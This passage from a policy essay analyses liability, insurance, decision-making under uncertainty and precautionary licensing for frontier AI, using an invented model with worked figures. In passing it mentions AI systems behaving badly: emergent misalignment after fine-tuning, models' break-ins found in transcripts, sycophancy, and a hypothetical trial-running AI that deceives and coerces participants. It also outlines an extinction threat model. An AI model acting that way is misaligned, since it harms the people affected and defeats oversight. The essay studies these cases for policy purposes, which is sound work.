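A partial exception is the discovery that a model's safeguards can weaken over a long conversation, which OpenAI acknowledged publicly on the day the Raines sued. This problem was more specific than the danger of chatbots talking about suicide, and a developer that tested only short conversations could have missed it. But it isn't comparable to emergent misalignment, which surprised even specialists. Courts haven't yet dealt with an AI hazard of that kind.

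### Why it can pay not to know

In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), the law professor Wendy Wagner argued that the rules on causation reward chemical manufacturers for not testing their products. A victim has to prove that the chemical can cause the disease, but often only the manufacturer has both the means and a reason to study it. If the manufacturer does no research, the victim may lose for lack of evidence.

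The invented model shows how this changes a developer's incentives. With p at 5%, a strictly liable developer expected costs of $100m without tests and $73m with them, so it ran the tests. But those figures hold only if victims always win. If victims can prove only half the time that the model caused the harm, the developer's expected cost without tests falls to $50m. With tests it is $53m, or $73m if the test records allow every victim to prove their case. Either way, the developer saves money by not testing, even though testing would still save society $27m.

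*Automotive Manufacturers Rising Litigation Risks Fuel Caution* (2025), by Morgan Lewis, a law firm that defends companies, warns carmakers that even a voluntary recall can invite a lawsuit. Victims' lawyers use the recall documents to argue that the manufacturer knew about the defect before it sold the car. The firm advises carmakers to coordinate what their legal, compliance and technical teams write about recalls, not to stop recalling cars. But an engineer who has to clear a safety warning with a lawyer may write a vaguer one.

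Ramakrishnan thinks the problem could be especially bad in frontier AI. Regulators can demand tests or reports from makers of cars and chemicals, but AI developers have faced much less of this pressure. If a developer finds a risk, victims may also be able to prove that it knew about the danger and claim punitive damages.

Fear of lawsuits doesn't always stop developers from disclosing problems, because a developer can use records that might help a plaintiff to show that it was careful. Anthropic published accounts of its models' break-ins, and OpenAI explained how it had missed sycophancy, although both accounts would be useful to a victim's lawyer. These examples don't show how many other findings developers have withheld, or how many tests they decided not to run.

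### What strict liability cures and what it makes worse

Van der Merwe and colleagues suggested in 2024 that strict liability might help with some risks, because a developer would no longer have to worry about creating evidence of its own negligence. Ramakrishnan, one of those colleagues, now thinks strict liability may do more harm than the problem it was meant to address.

Strict liability makes an internal warning less damaging to a company, since the victim can win without it. The warning would still matter somewhat, because juries tend to award more when they think the company behaved badly.

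However, a developer has more to gain under strict liability if nobody can trace the harm to its model, because it can't escape liability by showing that it was careful.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights publicly. If the developer keeps the model on its own computers, its logs may contain evidence that somebody used the model for a cyberattack. If it releases the weights, victims will find it much harder to prove which model the attacker used. Both negligence and strict liability therefore give the developer a reason to release the weights, which is the riskier choice. Under negligence, though, a court might find that the release was itself careless, which gives the developer a reason to hesitate. Ramakrishnan sees no equivalent reason under strict liability. This is slightly overstated, because a strictly liable developer would still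 pay for any attack that victims could trace to its model, and releasing the weights might lead to more attacks.

Negligence thus gives developers more reason to avoid written warnings, while strict liability gives them more reason to avoid logs that connect a model to an injury. Losing the logs may do more harm when nobody has imagined the hazard. Nobody at Anthropic had written a warning about the break-ins, for example, and the company found them by searching old transcripts.

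### Making ignorance expensive

Wagner proposed shifting the burden of proof. If a manufacturer had not done basic safety tests, a court would presume that its product caused the victim's illness unless the manufacturer could show otherwise.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider making developers pay damages greater than the harm they caused in some cases. These could include failing to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose a harmful incident, or failing to employ competent independent evaluators. In the invented example, suppose again that victims of an untested model win half the time and that test records would let all of them win. Damages of one and a half times the harm would then be just enough to make testing worthwhile. A developer would expect to pay $75m if it skipped the tests and $73m if it ran them.

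Ramakrishnan also proposes penalizing a developer for not using a safety precaution that a comparable developer already used, if the precaution might well have prevented a catastrophe. This could help with new hazards because only one developer has to think of the precaution for the others to have a strong reason to copy it. Ramakrishnan raises the possibility, too, of making a company's directors personally liable after a catastrophe if the company hadn't employed independent evaluators.

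All these penalties depend on a victim winning a lawsuit. If victims of an untested model could prove their case only one time in ten, damages would have to be more than seven times the harm to make the developer test the model. Raising damages also has little effect on a company that the original damages would bankrupt, although personal liability might still worry its directors.

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about safety records. They want developers to document how they look for risks, what trade-offs they make and why, and argue that this would reduce the liability of responsible companies. American courts can already use voluntary standards as evidence of reasonable care, and they don't have to accept an industry's usual practice as reasonable. In a 1932 case, Hand found that tugboats should have carried working radios even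 though most did not.

Kierans and colleagues also draw on nuclear power. Decker and Rauhut consulted judges, lawyers and insurers, and concluded that an operator that keeps thorough records of how it manages risk can significantly reduce its liability and get insurance more easily. But before the Fukushima disaster, Japan's nuclear industry followed formal procedures while overlooking what other researchers called "uncomfortable knowledge".

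These findings are compatible with Ramakrishnan's argument. Records help a developer that dealt with a danger it found, but hurt one that released the model anyway. The difficult cases involve ambiguous evidence, like much of what METR saw at Anthropic. A developer might reasonably dismiss a strange test result that a jury later treats as a warning. Developers therefore have the most reason to fear investigating hazards that are poorly understood.

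Kierans and colleagues would encourage documentation with a scheme modeled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the American nuclear industry's liability for accidents. A federal body could certify developers that meet high standards, offering a cap on liability as an incentive to apply. This should make developers less afraid of what they might find. But a cap also reduces what a developer saves by preventing a very large accident, so the developer has less reason to look for hazards the standards don't cover. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that such legal shields could freeze safety practices while people still know little about AI safety.

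### Liability or regulation?

One way to tell whether a remedy is still liability is to ask what would happen to a developer that ignored it and harmed nobody. Under a rule of extra damages, nothing would happen, so the rule is still liability even though the legislature has decided what a careful developer should do. A law that required every developer to hire evaluators and fined those that didn't would be regulation. California and New York already have some regulation of this kind, which requires frontier developers to disclose their safety protocols whether or not anyone has been hurt. Voluntary certification falls in between, because a developer can stay out, but one that joins has to follow rules before any harm occurs.

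Ramakrishnan argued in the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that detailed regulation of AI might be premature and that the law should build on liability instead. By 2026, Ramakrishnan had concluded that highly dangerous AI abilities were emerging and that penalties after the event would probably not be enough without a legal duty to investigate risks. The case for such a duty is strongest when victims can't trace the harm or when the damages would bankrupt the developer. For smaller, traceable harms, extra damages might be enough.

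Lawsuits would still be a useful source of information alongside regulators and evaluators. Hemel (2016) argues in *Tort Law as a Public Good* that courts have some advantages over agencies, because the two sides challenge each other and have equally large stakes, and because courts are further from interest-group politics. An evaluator that relies on a developer for work has less reason than a plaintiff to challenge it.

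A legislature that required outside evaluation would also have to decide whether victims could use the results in court. If they could, developers would be careful about what they showed the evaluators. If not, victims would lose valuable evidence. As a compromise, American aviation law lets victims suing for damages use the facts that the National Transportation Safety Board's investigators collected, but not the Board's published findings on the probable cause of the crash. Victims have to prove the cause for themselves.

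## Deciding and insuring without probabilities

Even if courts and outside evaluators reveal all of a developer's records, everyone may still be unsure how likely a model is to do serious harm. Somebody still has to decide whether to test, release or insure the model. Suppose the experts on the invented model agree only that p, the probability of the $2bn hazard, is between 0.5% and 20%. Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing in this position, and the rules sometimes lead to different decisions.

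### Four ways to choose

The usual rule is to choose the option with the best expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes the general version, expected utility theory, as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, and counts imprecise probabilities among the four main challenges to it. An official can avoid this challenge by picking a best guess. If the guess is 5%, releasing the invented model untested costs $100m on average and testing it first costs $73m, so the official requires the tests. If the guess is 2%, the figures are $40m and $47.2m, and the official doesn't require them. The method is simple, but its result doesn't show how close the two guesses are.

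Under maximin, you ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Withholding the invented model loses $400m, while releasing it could do $2bn of harm, so a developer following maximin would withhold it however small p is. A test that sometimes fails also has no value under maximin. If the developer had to release the model, it would skip the tests, because its worst outcome would be $2bn without them and $2.03bn if it ran them and they missed the hazard.

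Sunstein understands why people want to eliminate the worst case when they don't know the odds, but he sees serious problems with this approach. It may impose high costs and risks, give up large benefits, or create new risks that are just as uncertain. For instance, withholding the invented model might send its customers to a rival's untested model.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed a milder version, called maxmin expected utility. The decision maker accepts a set of probabilities instead of a single one, works out the expected value of each option under every probability in the set, and judges the option by the lowest result. This rule fits a pattern Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. Many people would rather bet on a ball drawn from an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls than on one from an urn with an unknown mixture, whichever colour they have to bet on. A range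 of probabilities for the second urn that extends below 50% for each colour explains both preferences, which no single probability can do.

Minimax regret, which comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, compares each option with what would have been best. For each possible p, you work out how much more an option costs than the cheapest one available. You then choose the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The results for the invented model, in millions of dollars, are:

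| Plan | Expected cost if p is 0.5% | Expected cost if p is 20% | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without tests | 10 | 400 | 198 |
| Test, then release | 34.3 | 202 | 24.3 |
| Don't release | 400 | 400 | 390 |

Testing and then releasing ranks first under both maxmin expected utility and minimax regret. Its worst expected cost is $202m, compared with $400m for either alternative, and it is never more than $24.3m worse than whichever option turns out best.

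The two rules give different answers if p could be much higher. Once p exceeds about 43%, testing and releasing costs more than the $400m cost of keeping the model back, so if the range extends beyond that, maxmin expected utility rules out release even after testing. Minimax regret still favours testing and releasing if p could be as high as 50%. At 50%, that choice would cost $460m, only $60m more than keeping the model back, whereas keeping it back would cost $390m more than necessary if p were really 0.5%.

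Maxmin expected utility can also lead an official to abandon a plan halfway. Suppose p could be as high as 40%. Testing and releasing the model then has a worst expected cost of $374m, which is less than the cost of losing the model, so the official approves. If the tests find nothing, a p of 40% falls only to about 21%. Releasing the model would then do $421m of expected harm, so the official refuses. The official had approved the plan partly because the tests might have found the hazard and let the developer fix it.

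The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz concludes that "all rules for decision-making under ignorance are terrible" and that we should assign probabilities instead. His criticism is fair when applied to plain maximin. The two rules that use a range for p give more sensible advice here, but only because the range already contains a good deal of information about p.

### Who chooses the range

An official who uses maxmin expected utility needs to know only how high p could be. If the highest credible figure is 2%, the official won't require tests. At 20% the official will require them, and at 50% the official will ban the release. A developer therefore has reason to argue for a low upper limit, and a regulator who fears blame for an accident has reason to adopt a high one. The upper limit is no easier to know than p itself, and neither side can point to a record of similar models to show that the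 other is wrong.

The lower limit matters too if the official uses minimax regret. With a range of 0.5% to 4%, skipping the tests could cost $15.6m more than running them (at 4%), while running them could cost $24.3m more than skipping them (at 0.5%), so the official would skip them. An official using maxmin expected utility would require the tests, because that rule compares only the costs at 4%, which are $80m without the tests and $64.4m with them.

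An official could consult experts. In *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions*, Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2010) considered experts who each hold a set of probabilities. They showed that a decision maker who has to respect the experts' unanimous preferences must use a set of weighted averages of the experts' probabilities. But somebody still has to choose which weights to allow. Suppose one expert's range is 1% to 5% and another's is 10% to 50%. Equal weights give a range of 5.5% to 27.5%, and the official allows release after testing. If the official allows any weights, including full trust in the second expert, the range extends to 50% and the official blocks release.

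The choice of liability rule also determines whose estimate of the danger counts. Franzoni (2024) explains in *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree* that under strict liability, the injurer uses its own beliefs about the danger to decide how much to spend on care. Under negligence, the court sets the standard of care, and Franzoni argues that it should follow the victims' beliefs because the victims bear the loss when the injurer meets the standard.

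Which rule is better depends on who is more worried. If the developer thinks p is 2% and potential victims think it is 10%, the victims value a promise of full compensation at $200m, while the developer expects it to cost $40m. Both should prefer strict liability to leaving the loss with the victims. Franzoni would go further and set damages above the harm, because the victims value the extra payment more than the developer expects it to cost. An extra $1bn would be worth $100m to the victims and cost the developer $20m by its own estimate. If the developer is more worried, Franzoni's analysis favours negligence.

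It is odd to call this efficient, since the two sides can't both be right about p. They resemble litigants who go to trial because each is sure of winning. Franzoni responds by asking whether the arrangement would benefit both sides if they shared some single belief about p. The switch between liability rules mostly passes this test, though very large excess damages may fail it.

For AI, the more problematic assumption is that the parties' beliefs are known, reasonable and impossible to manipulate. A developer that would gain from seeming worried or calm can usually find an expert to support that position.

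### When the injurer distrusts the odds

Other models keep a single best guess but let people lack confidence in it. In 2007, the legal scholar Joshua Teitelbaum applied this idea to accidents that only the injurer can prevent. Chakravarty and Kelsey (2016), in *Ambiguity and Accident Law*, extended it to accidents that both sides can influence, with oil spills and chemical leaks in mind. An injurer in their model values an action at

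V = δ(1 − α)M + δαm + (1 − δ)E

where M is the best possible result, m is the worst and E is the expected result under the best guess. The number δ measures how little the injurer trusts that guess, and α measures pessimism. A complete pessimist (α = 1) gives all the weight of its doubts to the worst result, and a complete optimist (α = 0) gives it all to the best.

Chakravarty and Kelsey found that under strict liability, injurers who dislike ambiguity take too much care, because they give too much weight to the accident they would have to pay for. Optimists may take too little care. Too much care can lead a firm to abandon a project that would have benefited society.

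Suppose the developer of the invented model could halve the harm, from $2bn to $1bn, by limiting who can use the model. If the developer's best guess for p is 5%, this precaution is worth $50m. If δ is 0.2, a strictly liable developer would pay up to $240m for it if pessimistic, but only $40m if optimistic.

The tests work differently, because they make the harm less likely but no smaller. With or without them, the worst result is $2bn of damages and the best is that nothing goes wrong. The developer's doubts about p therefore make the tests look less useful, even to a pessimist. In this model, a strictly liable developer with a best guess of 5% skips the tests once δ is above about 0.47, however optimistic or pessimistic it is. So whether pessimism leads to too much care depends on the precaution. A pessimistic developer may spend heavily on limiting damage while neglecting research.

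Chakravarty and Kelsey think negligence will usually do better. An injurer that falls even slightly short of the required standard becomes liable, so it has a strong reason to comply even if its view of the odds is distorted. Suppose a court expects the tests and would hold a developer that skipped them liable for the whole harm. A pessimist always runs them, because that removes the threat of a $2bn payment. Even a complete optimist runs them unless δ is above about 0.69.

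But negligence requires a court to set the standard of care. Franzoni (2015), in *Optimal liability design under risk and ambiguity*, points out that Teitelbaum assumed ambiguity distorted only the injurer's judgment, not the court's or the victim's. A court that knows the right precaution can protect everybody from a confused injurer, but if the court is as confused as the developer, negligence may make every developer repeat the court's mistake. The case for negligence is therefore good for known precautions, such as the $30m tests, and much weaker when nobody knows what a careful developer should do.

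Economists haven't settled the question even in theory. *The Negligence Rule Specificity under Radical Uncertainty* models injurers and victims who disagree about both the probability and the size of the harm. It finds that only strict liability leads injurers to take the best level of care, as long as they can pay for the damage.

### Who should carry an uncertain loss

Franzoni treats dislike of ambiguity as reasonable, not as an error for the law to correct. If scientists can't say whether a chemical causes cancer in 1% or 9% of the people exposed to it, it makes sense for those people to worry more than they would about a firm estimate of 5%. Somebody has to bear that uncertainty, and the law should consider who can bear it most easily.

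In Franzoni's model, the amount a person would pay to be rid of an uncertain loss, beyond its expected value, is roughly

½ρσ²L² + ½θτ²L²

where L is the loss. The first term is for ordinary risk. In the second, θ measures the person's dislike of ambiguity and τ² measures how widely the plausible probabilities are spread. As evidence accumulates and the estimates converge, the second term shrinks to zero.

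Both terms grow with the square of the loss, so dividing a loss among many people makes it much easier to bear. If two otherwise identical people share a loss equally, each bears a quarter of the original burden, and together they bear half. *Liability Law under Scientific Uncertainty* (Franzoni, 2017) therefore finds negligence better when harm falls on a very large number of victims. It finds strict liability better when the injurer minds uncertainty less than the victims do and can estimate the probability of harm more precisely. On this reasoning, an AI accident that costs two million people $1,000 each would favour negligence, while one that kills 200 people would favour strict liability if the developer is a large company that understands its model better than the victims do.

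Under negligence, dislike of uncertainty justifies a higher standard of care only if the safest precautions are also the most reliable. A limit on who can use a model has fairly predictable effects, while an experimental form of training may remove a dangerous tendency or merely hide it. The training might reduce the average estimate of p more than the limit would and still leave victims with greater uncertainty.

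Franzoni excludes scientifically unknowable risks, so none of this covers a hazard that nobody has thought of. In *Tort Liability and Unawareness*, Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum consider people who are unaware that an act can cause harm and later find out. They assume that when people learn of a new possibility, they assign it some probability without changing the relative odds of the possibilities they already knew. For example, if people thought a model was nine times as likely to be safe as to have a known flaw, they still think so after learning that it could have a different flaw.

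They argue that negligence has an important advantage in such a world because when a court sets a standard of due care, it tells every other injurer about the updated probability of harm. For example, a court that held a developer careless for not testing fine-tuned models would alert the whole industry. But this benefit comes only after somebody has discovered the hazard, and other developers might learn as much from a published research paper.

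### When the developer can't pay

Everything so far assumes that the developer can pay for the harm. If its assets are only $500m, the remaining $1.5bn of a $2bn accident falls on the victims. With p at 5%, a strictly liable developer with $500m expects to pay $25m if it skips the tests. If it runs them, it expects to pay $43m, made up of $30m for the tests, an average of $3m for the fix and $10m for hazards that the tests miss. It therefore doesn't test, although testing would save society $27m. The developer would need assets of about $1.1bn for the tests to be worthwhile to it.

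Ramakrishnan argues that when damages could bankrupt a developer, negligence gives it more incentive to be careful than strict liability does. For example, suppose a developer with assets below $1 trillion can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% chance of disaster. A disaster would cost $1 trillion under the first release and $5 trillion under the second, but the second is more profitable. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, the safer release gives it a better chance of persuading a jury that it was careful, and so of keeping its assets.

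Ramakrishnan gives a more detailed example in which a developer with $5bn chooses between three safety programmes to prevent a $200bn disaster. The costs implied by these figures, in millions of dollars, are:

| Programme | Price | Chance of disaster | Developer's total under strict liability | Society's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 1,050 |
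| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 400 |

A strictly liable developer chooses the basic programme. If a jury would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, negligence leads to more care, because the developer can spend $50m on that programme and owe nothing, rather than face an expected cost of $60m with the basic one. But if the jury would accept only the comprehensive programme, the developer would have to spend $200m to avoid that $60m, so it would stay with the basic one. Negligence gives it some reason to adopt the best programme, as Ramakrishnan says, but on these figures the reason is far too weak to change its choice.

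The same is true of the invented model. A developer with $500m that escapes liability by testing expects to pay $33m, more than the $25m it expects to pay if it doesn't test. Only developers with assets between about $660m and $1.1bn would test under negligence but not under strict liability. This assumes that the court charges a developer that skipped the tests for the whole harm. If the court charges it only for hazards that the tests would have found, the developer needs $1.1bn before it will test, as under strict liability.

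Ramakrishnan also expects negligence to change who has influence inside the company. Under a negligence rule, a company's chief lawyer can tell its managers that following the best safety practices may save the firm from ruin. Under strict liability the lawyer can't make that argument, and the decision may fall to businesspeople and programmers who worry less about such risks. This seems plausible, though a chief lawyer who knows the firm faces an expected cost of at most $25m may not push very hard either.

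### Damages for a near miss

Weil would deal with uncollectable damages by making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. If an AI system does modest harm in a way that could easily have led to a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that didn't happen. One of Weil's examples is a system that runs a drug trial and manipulates people into taking part. The injured participants can sue for ordinary damages, but the incident also shows that the developer released a system that would deceive and coerce people.

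Weil explained the calculation to the podcaster Daniel Filan in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. Suppose releasing a system had a 0.01% chance of killing a million people and a 0.0001% chance of wiping out humanity. At $10m per life, a figure that American regulators use, the expected harm is $1bn from the first risk and about $80bn from the second. Weil would spread such sums across the smaller cases that courts can hear. More would go to cases where preventing the small harm would also have reduced the larger risk. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the damages by suppressing minor incidents without making its model safer.

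This could restore the incentive to test the invented model. Suppose the same flaw might also cause a small accident, ten times as likely as the $2bn one. A court could add $150m to the damages for the small accident. The developer with $500m would then expect to pay an extra $75m if it didn't test, which brings its expected cost back to the full $100m.

But if the small accident were only half as likely as the large one, the court would have to add $3bn, which the developer couldn't pay either. Weil accepts this limit. With 1,000 warning accidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount, but with ten warnings the limit is only ten times that amount. If warnings prove rare, Weil would consider requiring developers to get approval before release.

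American law is another obstacle, because courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and constitutional limits restrict how far they can exceed ordinary damages. The Institute for Law & AI notes that some precedents support high multiples of ordinary damages. It also argues that punitive damages are meant to deter conduct that ordinary damages would deter too little, which has little to do with malice. That is a good argument for changing the law, but a legislature would probably have to do it.

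The more serious difficulty is that a jury would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that nobody has seen. Weil expects each side's experts to offer competing figures, and thinks juries can make large mistakes without ruining the incentive, as long as they don't consistently err in one direction. The way the system failed would also be evidence of what the developer should have known at release. But under Knightian uncertainty, nobody can check for such a bias, and a jury that has just heard about a near miss may well exaggerate the danger.

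Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, defends liability partly because it works even when people disagree about the risks. A regulator needs some agreement before it can write a rule, while damages automatically rise with the injuries that occur. This is true of ordinary damages but not of damages for a catastrophe that didn't occur, because people would then disagree about its probability in court instead of in the legislature.

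### What insurers will cover

Compulsory insurance can also make a developer answer for more than its assets. If the law required $2bn of cover and an insurer thought p was 5%, a fair premium would be $100m without tests and $40m for a developer that ran the tests and fixed what they found. The tests and fixes cost $33m, so the developer would pay $73m in total with tests and $100m without, and would choose to test.

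Insurance can do this only if the developer is liable. A draft report for California's government on frontier AI suggested that insurance might make companies bear the costs they impose. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, replied that insurance probably won't work without liability. A company that never has to compensate its victims has little reason to buy liability insurance.

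In 2025, some insurers began to withdraw from AI risks. In November, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies excluding liabilities related to AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American industry, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026.

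Other insurers saw a new market. In 2025, some at Lloyd's of London began covering losses caused by underperforming AI tools such as chatbots, under a policy arranged by a start-up called Armilla. Armilla first assesses the tool, and the insurers pay only if it performs worse than the assessment led them to expect. This suits errors that can be counted, because an insurer can measure a chatbot's accuracy at the start and compare it with later results. It would do little for someone facing a single disaster of a kind that has never happened.

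A disaster may also be too large to insure. Weil told Filan that insurance policies currently tend to cover at most around $10 billion. Weil's original proposal assumed that harms up to $1 trillion might be insurable, but Weil now suggests starting with a lower limit and raising it for any developer that can show it has more cover.

### What an ignorant insurer can teach

A premium can summarize what an insurer has learned from thousands of claims, but a premium for the invented model would mostly reflect which end of the range the insurer feared. Expected claims for an untested model are $10m at 0.5% and $400m at 20%. If an insurer charged $400m, the developer could infer that insurers are cautious, but not that the model is dangerous.

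The discount for testing might still be useful. An insurer that priced everything at 20% would charge $160m instead of $400m if the developer agreed to run the tests and fix any hazard they found. That $240m discount is far more than the cost of testing. But at 0.5% the discount would be only $6m, and the developer would turn it down. An insurer doesn't need to know p exactly to encourage testing, but it must believe that p is not near the bottom of the range.

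Experience would narrow the range slowly. An insurer that covered ten similar models without a claim would have good reason to doubt that p was 20%, since ten safe releases would then happen only about one time in nine. It still couldn't tell 0.5% from 5%, because a clean record would be likely at either figure. And frontier models don't stay similar for long, so ten safe releases of older models may be weak evidence about the next one.

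Insurers can also pay for research into risks instead of waiting to learn from accidents. Weil and Arnold expect insurance to reward more accurate measurement and prediction of risk, and Weil notes that insurers will depend on technical evaluations to decide which systems to cover and what to charge. An insurer may be better placed than a single developer to pay for such work. No developer would spend $60m inventing tests that saved it only $27m, but an insurer that covered five such developers could. Covering all five would also be a larger gamble, because if their models shared an undiscovered flaw, the claims could reach $10bn at once, about as much as the largest policies now cover.

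## Precautionary licensing and the value of waiting

Under precautionary licensing, an authority can forbid a risky release, even by a developer that couldn't pay for the damage. An insurer can make such a release expensive but can't forbid it.

Registration and safety standards restrict developers less than licensing does. Registration only requires a developer to tell the authority what it is doing. Under a safety standard, the developer must meet set requirements, such as running a particular test, but can then release the model without approval. Under licensing, the developer can't release the model until officials approve it, so the model stays unreleased if they are ignorant, slow or divided.

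Some proposals fall between liability and licensing. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators want a duty of care for AI firms and a federal power to block unsafe models. If developers can go ahead unless an official objects, this power is weaker than a licensing requirement, because an official who is unaware of a hazard has no reason to object.

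The stage at which the developer needs a licence also matters. An authority deciding on a release can examine the finished model, but before training there is no model to test, so the authority must rely on the developer's earlier models, security and plans. The model in the invented example already exists, so only the licence to release matters there.

### Required experiments plus a veto

The usual precedent for precautionary licensing is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Carpenter calls its system for drugs "approval regulation", in which a firm has to run experiments on a new product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may sell it. Approval regulation requires both the experiments and the regulator's decision. Many governments make firms pay a fee or fill in a form before they enter a market but require no experiments, and the FDA itself inspects most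 foods without approving them first.

A drug company tests a new molecule on animals, then on healthy people to see whether it is toxic, and then on patients to see whether it is safe and effective. It submits an enormous file of results to the FDA. After approval, the FDA can still demand more trials, change the label or take the drug off the market.

This system developed slowly. A 1906 American law let the federal government inspect drugs and remove them from sale. In 1938 Congress began requiring companies to get approval before selling a drug, and in 1962 it began requiring proof that the drug worked. Carpenter points out that officials had already worked out much of the method for judging effectiveness while reviewing drugs for safety.

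### What an ignorant licensor can do

The best argument for giving a veto to a licensor that knows no more about a new hazard than the developer does is that the veto makes firms produce evidence that would not otherwise exist. Without that evidence, the licensor would seem to have no basis for approving or refusing a license. A regulator usually wants more assurance than the firm would want for itself, so the firm runs more experiments. Drug companies also make most of their profit from their newest products, which gives even a rich company good reason to maintain good relations with the regulator.

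In the invented model, licensing can work where liability fails. A strictly liable developer with assets of $500m skips the $30m tests because bankruptcy limits what it can lose in a lawsuit. If a licence requires the tests, skipping them means giving up an AI model worth $400m, so the developer runs them. The licensor can justify this requirement without knowing p, the probability of the hazard, as long as it believes p is above about 2.6%, the point at which the tests are worth their cost.

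Deciding how much evidence is enough is harder. If p is 5%, a clean test lowers it to about 2%. If the licensor insists on less than 1%, the developer has to pay for a second test. If that test is as accurate as the first and independent of it, another clean result lowers p to about 0.8%. But the second test costs $30m and saves only about $23m on average. Carpenter says that whether the extra experiments are desirable depends partly on how far their results are a public good. If other developers could use the findings, the second test might easily be worthwhile.

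The reply is much weaker for hazards nobody has thought of. A licensor could demand open-ended exploration, but a developer has a strong reason not to look, because it may lose a licence worth $400m if it finds something strange.

Drug regulators limit this problem by monitoring the experiments. A company needs permission before it gives a new drug to people in a trial, and the regulator sees the results at roughly the same time as the company. Even so, companies leave many important trials unreported. An AI developer can run an experiment on its own computers in an afternoon without anyone outside the company knowing about it.

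### Where frontier AI differs from drugs

Approval regulation depends on knowing what usually goes wrong, which is known for medicine but not for frontier AI. The regulator must also be able to define the product, identify who makes it, and detect anyone developing or selling it without permission.

A drug stays the same after approval, so results from thousands of patients all concern one product. Developers can alter a model's behaviour after it is licensed by adding and training a small number of extra weights, a method called low-rank adaptation. If every altered version needs a licence, the licensor has too many to examine properly, but if only the original needs one, dangerous versions can be released without review. Emergent misalignment is an example, because a licence for GPT-4o would have been a poor guide to the same model after it was fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code.

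Frontier developers may be easier to find, because training a frontier model takes so much computing power that an authority might detect it from spending or energy use. Rival companies may also monitor each other. Carpenter thinks approval regulation is more feasible with fewer producers. But many companies deploy and adapt models, and it is unclear whether one agency could regulate them too.

Even the FDA struggles to enforce its demands once a drug is on sale. Carpenter cites a study of drugs approved in 2008, whose makers had promised 85 follow-up studies and had completed 26 of them five years later. An AI licensor that approved a model on condition of further research could expect similar trouble, and would have much less time to enforce the condition before a newer model replaced the approved one.

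Refusing a license also achieves less for an AI model than for a drug. A drug that fails its trials goes unused and is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a rejected model is still a file on the developer's computers, where somebody could steal it or the developer could use it internally.

Carpenter considers treating model testing like the stress tests that regulators run on banks. This would address some of these problems, because a tester can probe one model for weaknesses without a large sample of identical products. But Carpenter knows of no financial regulator that requires a product to pass a stress test before release, so someone would still have to work out which results justify refusing a license.

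Carpenter concludes that simply copying the FDA would be a mistake, but that governments could experiment with parts of its system. They might begin with registration to see how much useful evidence it produces and how often people build models without registering. This seems sensible as long as the early hazards are survivable. He acknowledges that the most severe hazards might not leave time to learn from the experiment.

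### Three precautionary principles

Supporters of licensing often appeal to the precautionary principle, but it has more than twenty definitions. Kaivanto (2025) compares three of them in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*.

The weak version of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage shouldn't use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The strong version, from a 1998 conference at Wingspread in Wisconsin, drops the reference to costs and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead with an activity. A third version, which Kaivanto calls super-strong, forbids an activity until scientists show that the damage will not occur.

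Like the strong version of the precautionary principle, licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it doesn't commit the authority to a particular standard of proof. Nobody could meet the super-strong standard, because testing can't reduce the chance of a hazard to zero. If p, the probability that the hypothetical model is hazardous, starts at 5%, it would still be about one in 180,000 after ten clean, independent tests.

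Kaivanto defends the weak version, interpreting it as a comparison of two mistakes. Blocking the invented model when it is safe loses $400m. Releasing it when it is hazardous loses $1.6bn, the harm minus the value of the model. Without further evidence, the expected losses are equal when p, the probability that the model is hazardous, is 20%. Better evidence creates a middle range in which the regulator should wait and monitor, but if one mistake would lose far more than the other, the regulator is justified in acting at once.

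This also suggests why precaution is so divisive. People who don't trust the tests can rely only on their own estimates, so someone who puts p at 10% will want the model released, someone who puts it at 30% will want it banned, and no test result could bring them to agree.

### The legal case for acting early

*Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson 2024) uses maximin to make a legal case for precaution. Tokson was answering the computer scientists behind the AI Snake Oil newsletter, who had argued that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are too speculative to guide policy, and that the state shouldn't limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

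Tokson replies that this principle would invalidate much of existing law. Governments already act on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities. This is a good reply to anyone who would wait for precise probabilities before acting, and it doesn't depend on maximin.

Tokson also thinks the estimates have more basis than the sceptics allow. You can split extinction into three steps: somebody builds an extremely capable AI, its goals conflict with ours, and it wipes us out. Each step has partial precedents, such as chess programs that beat every human, systems that pursued the wrong goal, and species that humans have driven to extinction. You then multiply the probabilities of the steps to estimate the probability of extinction.

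I find this less convincing, because multiplying the probabilities also compounds the disagreement about them. If reasonable people put each step anywhere between 10% and 80%, the result is between 0.1% and 51%. That range is a reason to take the danger seriously, but a licensor can't use it to decide whether to hold a model back for a month or a decade.

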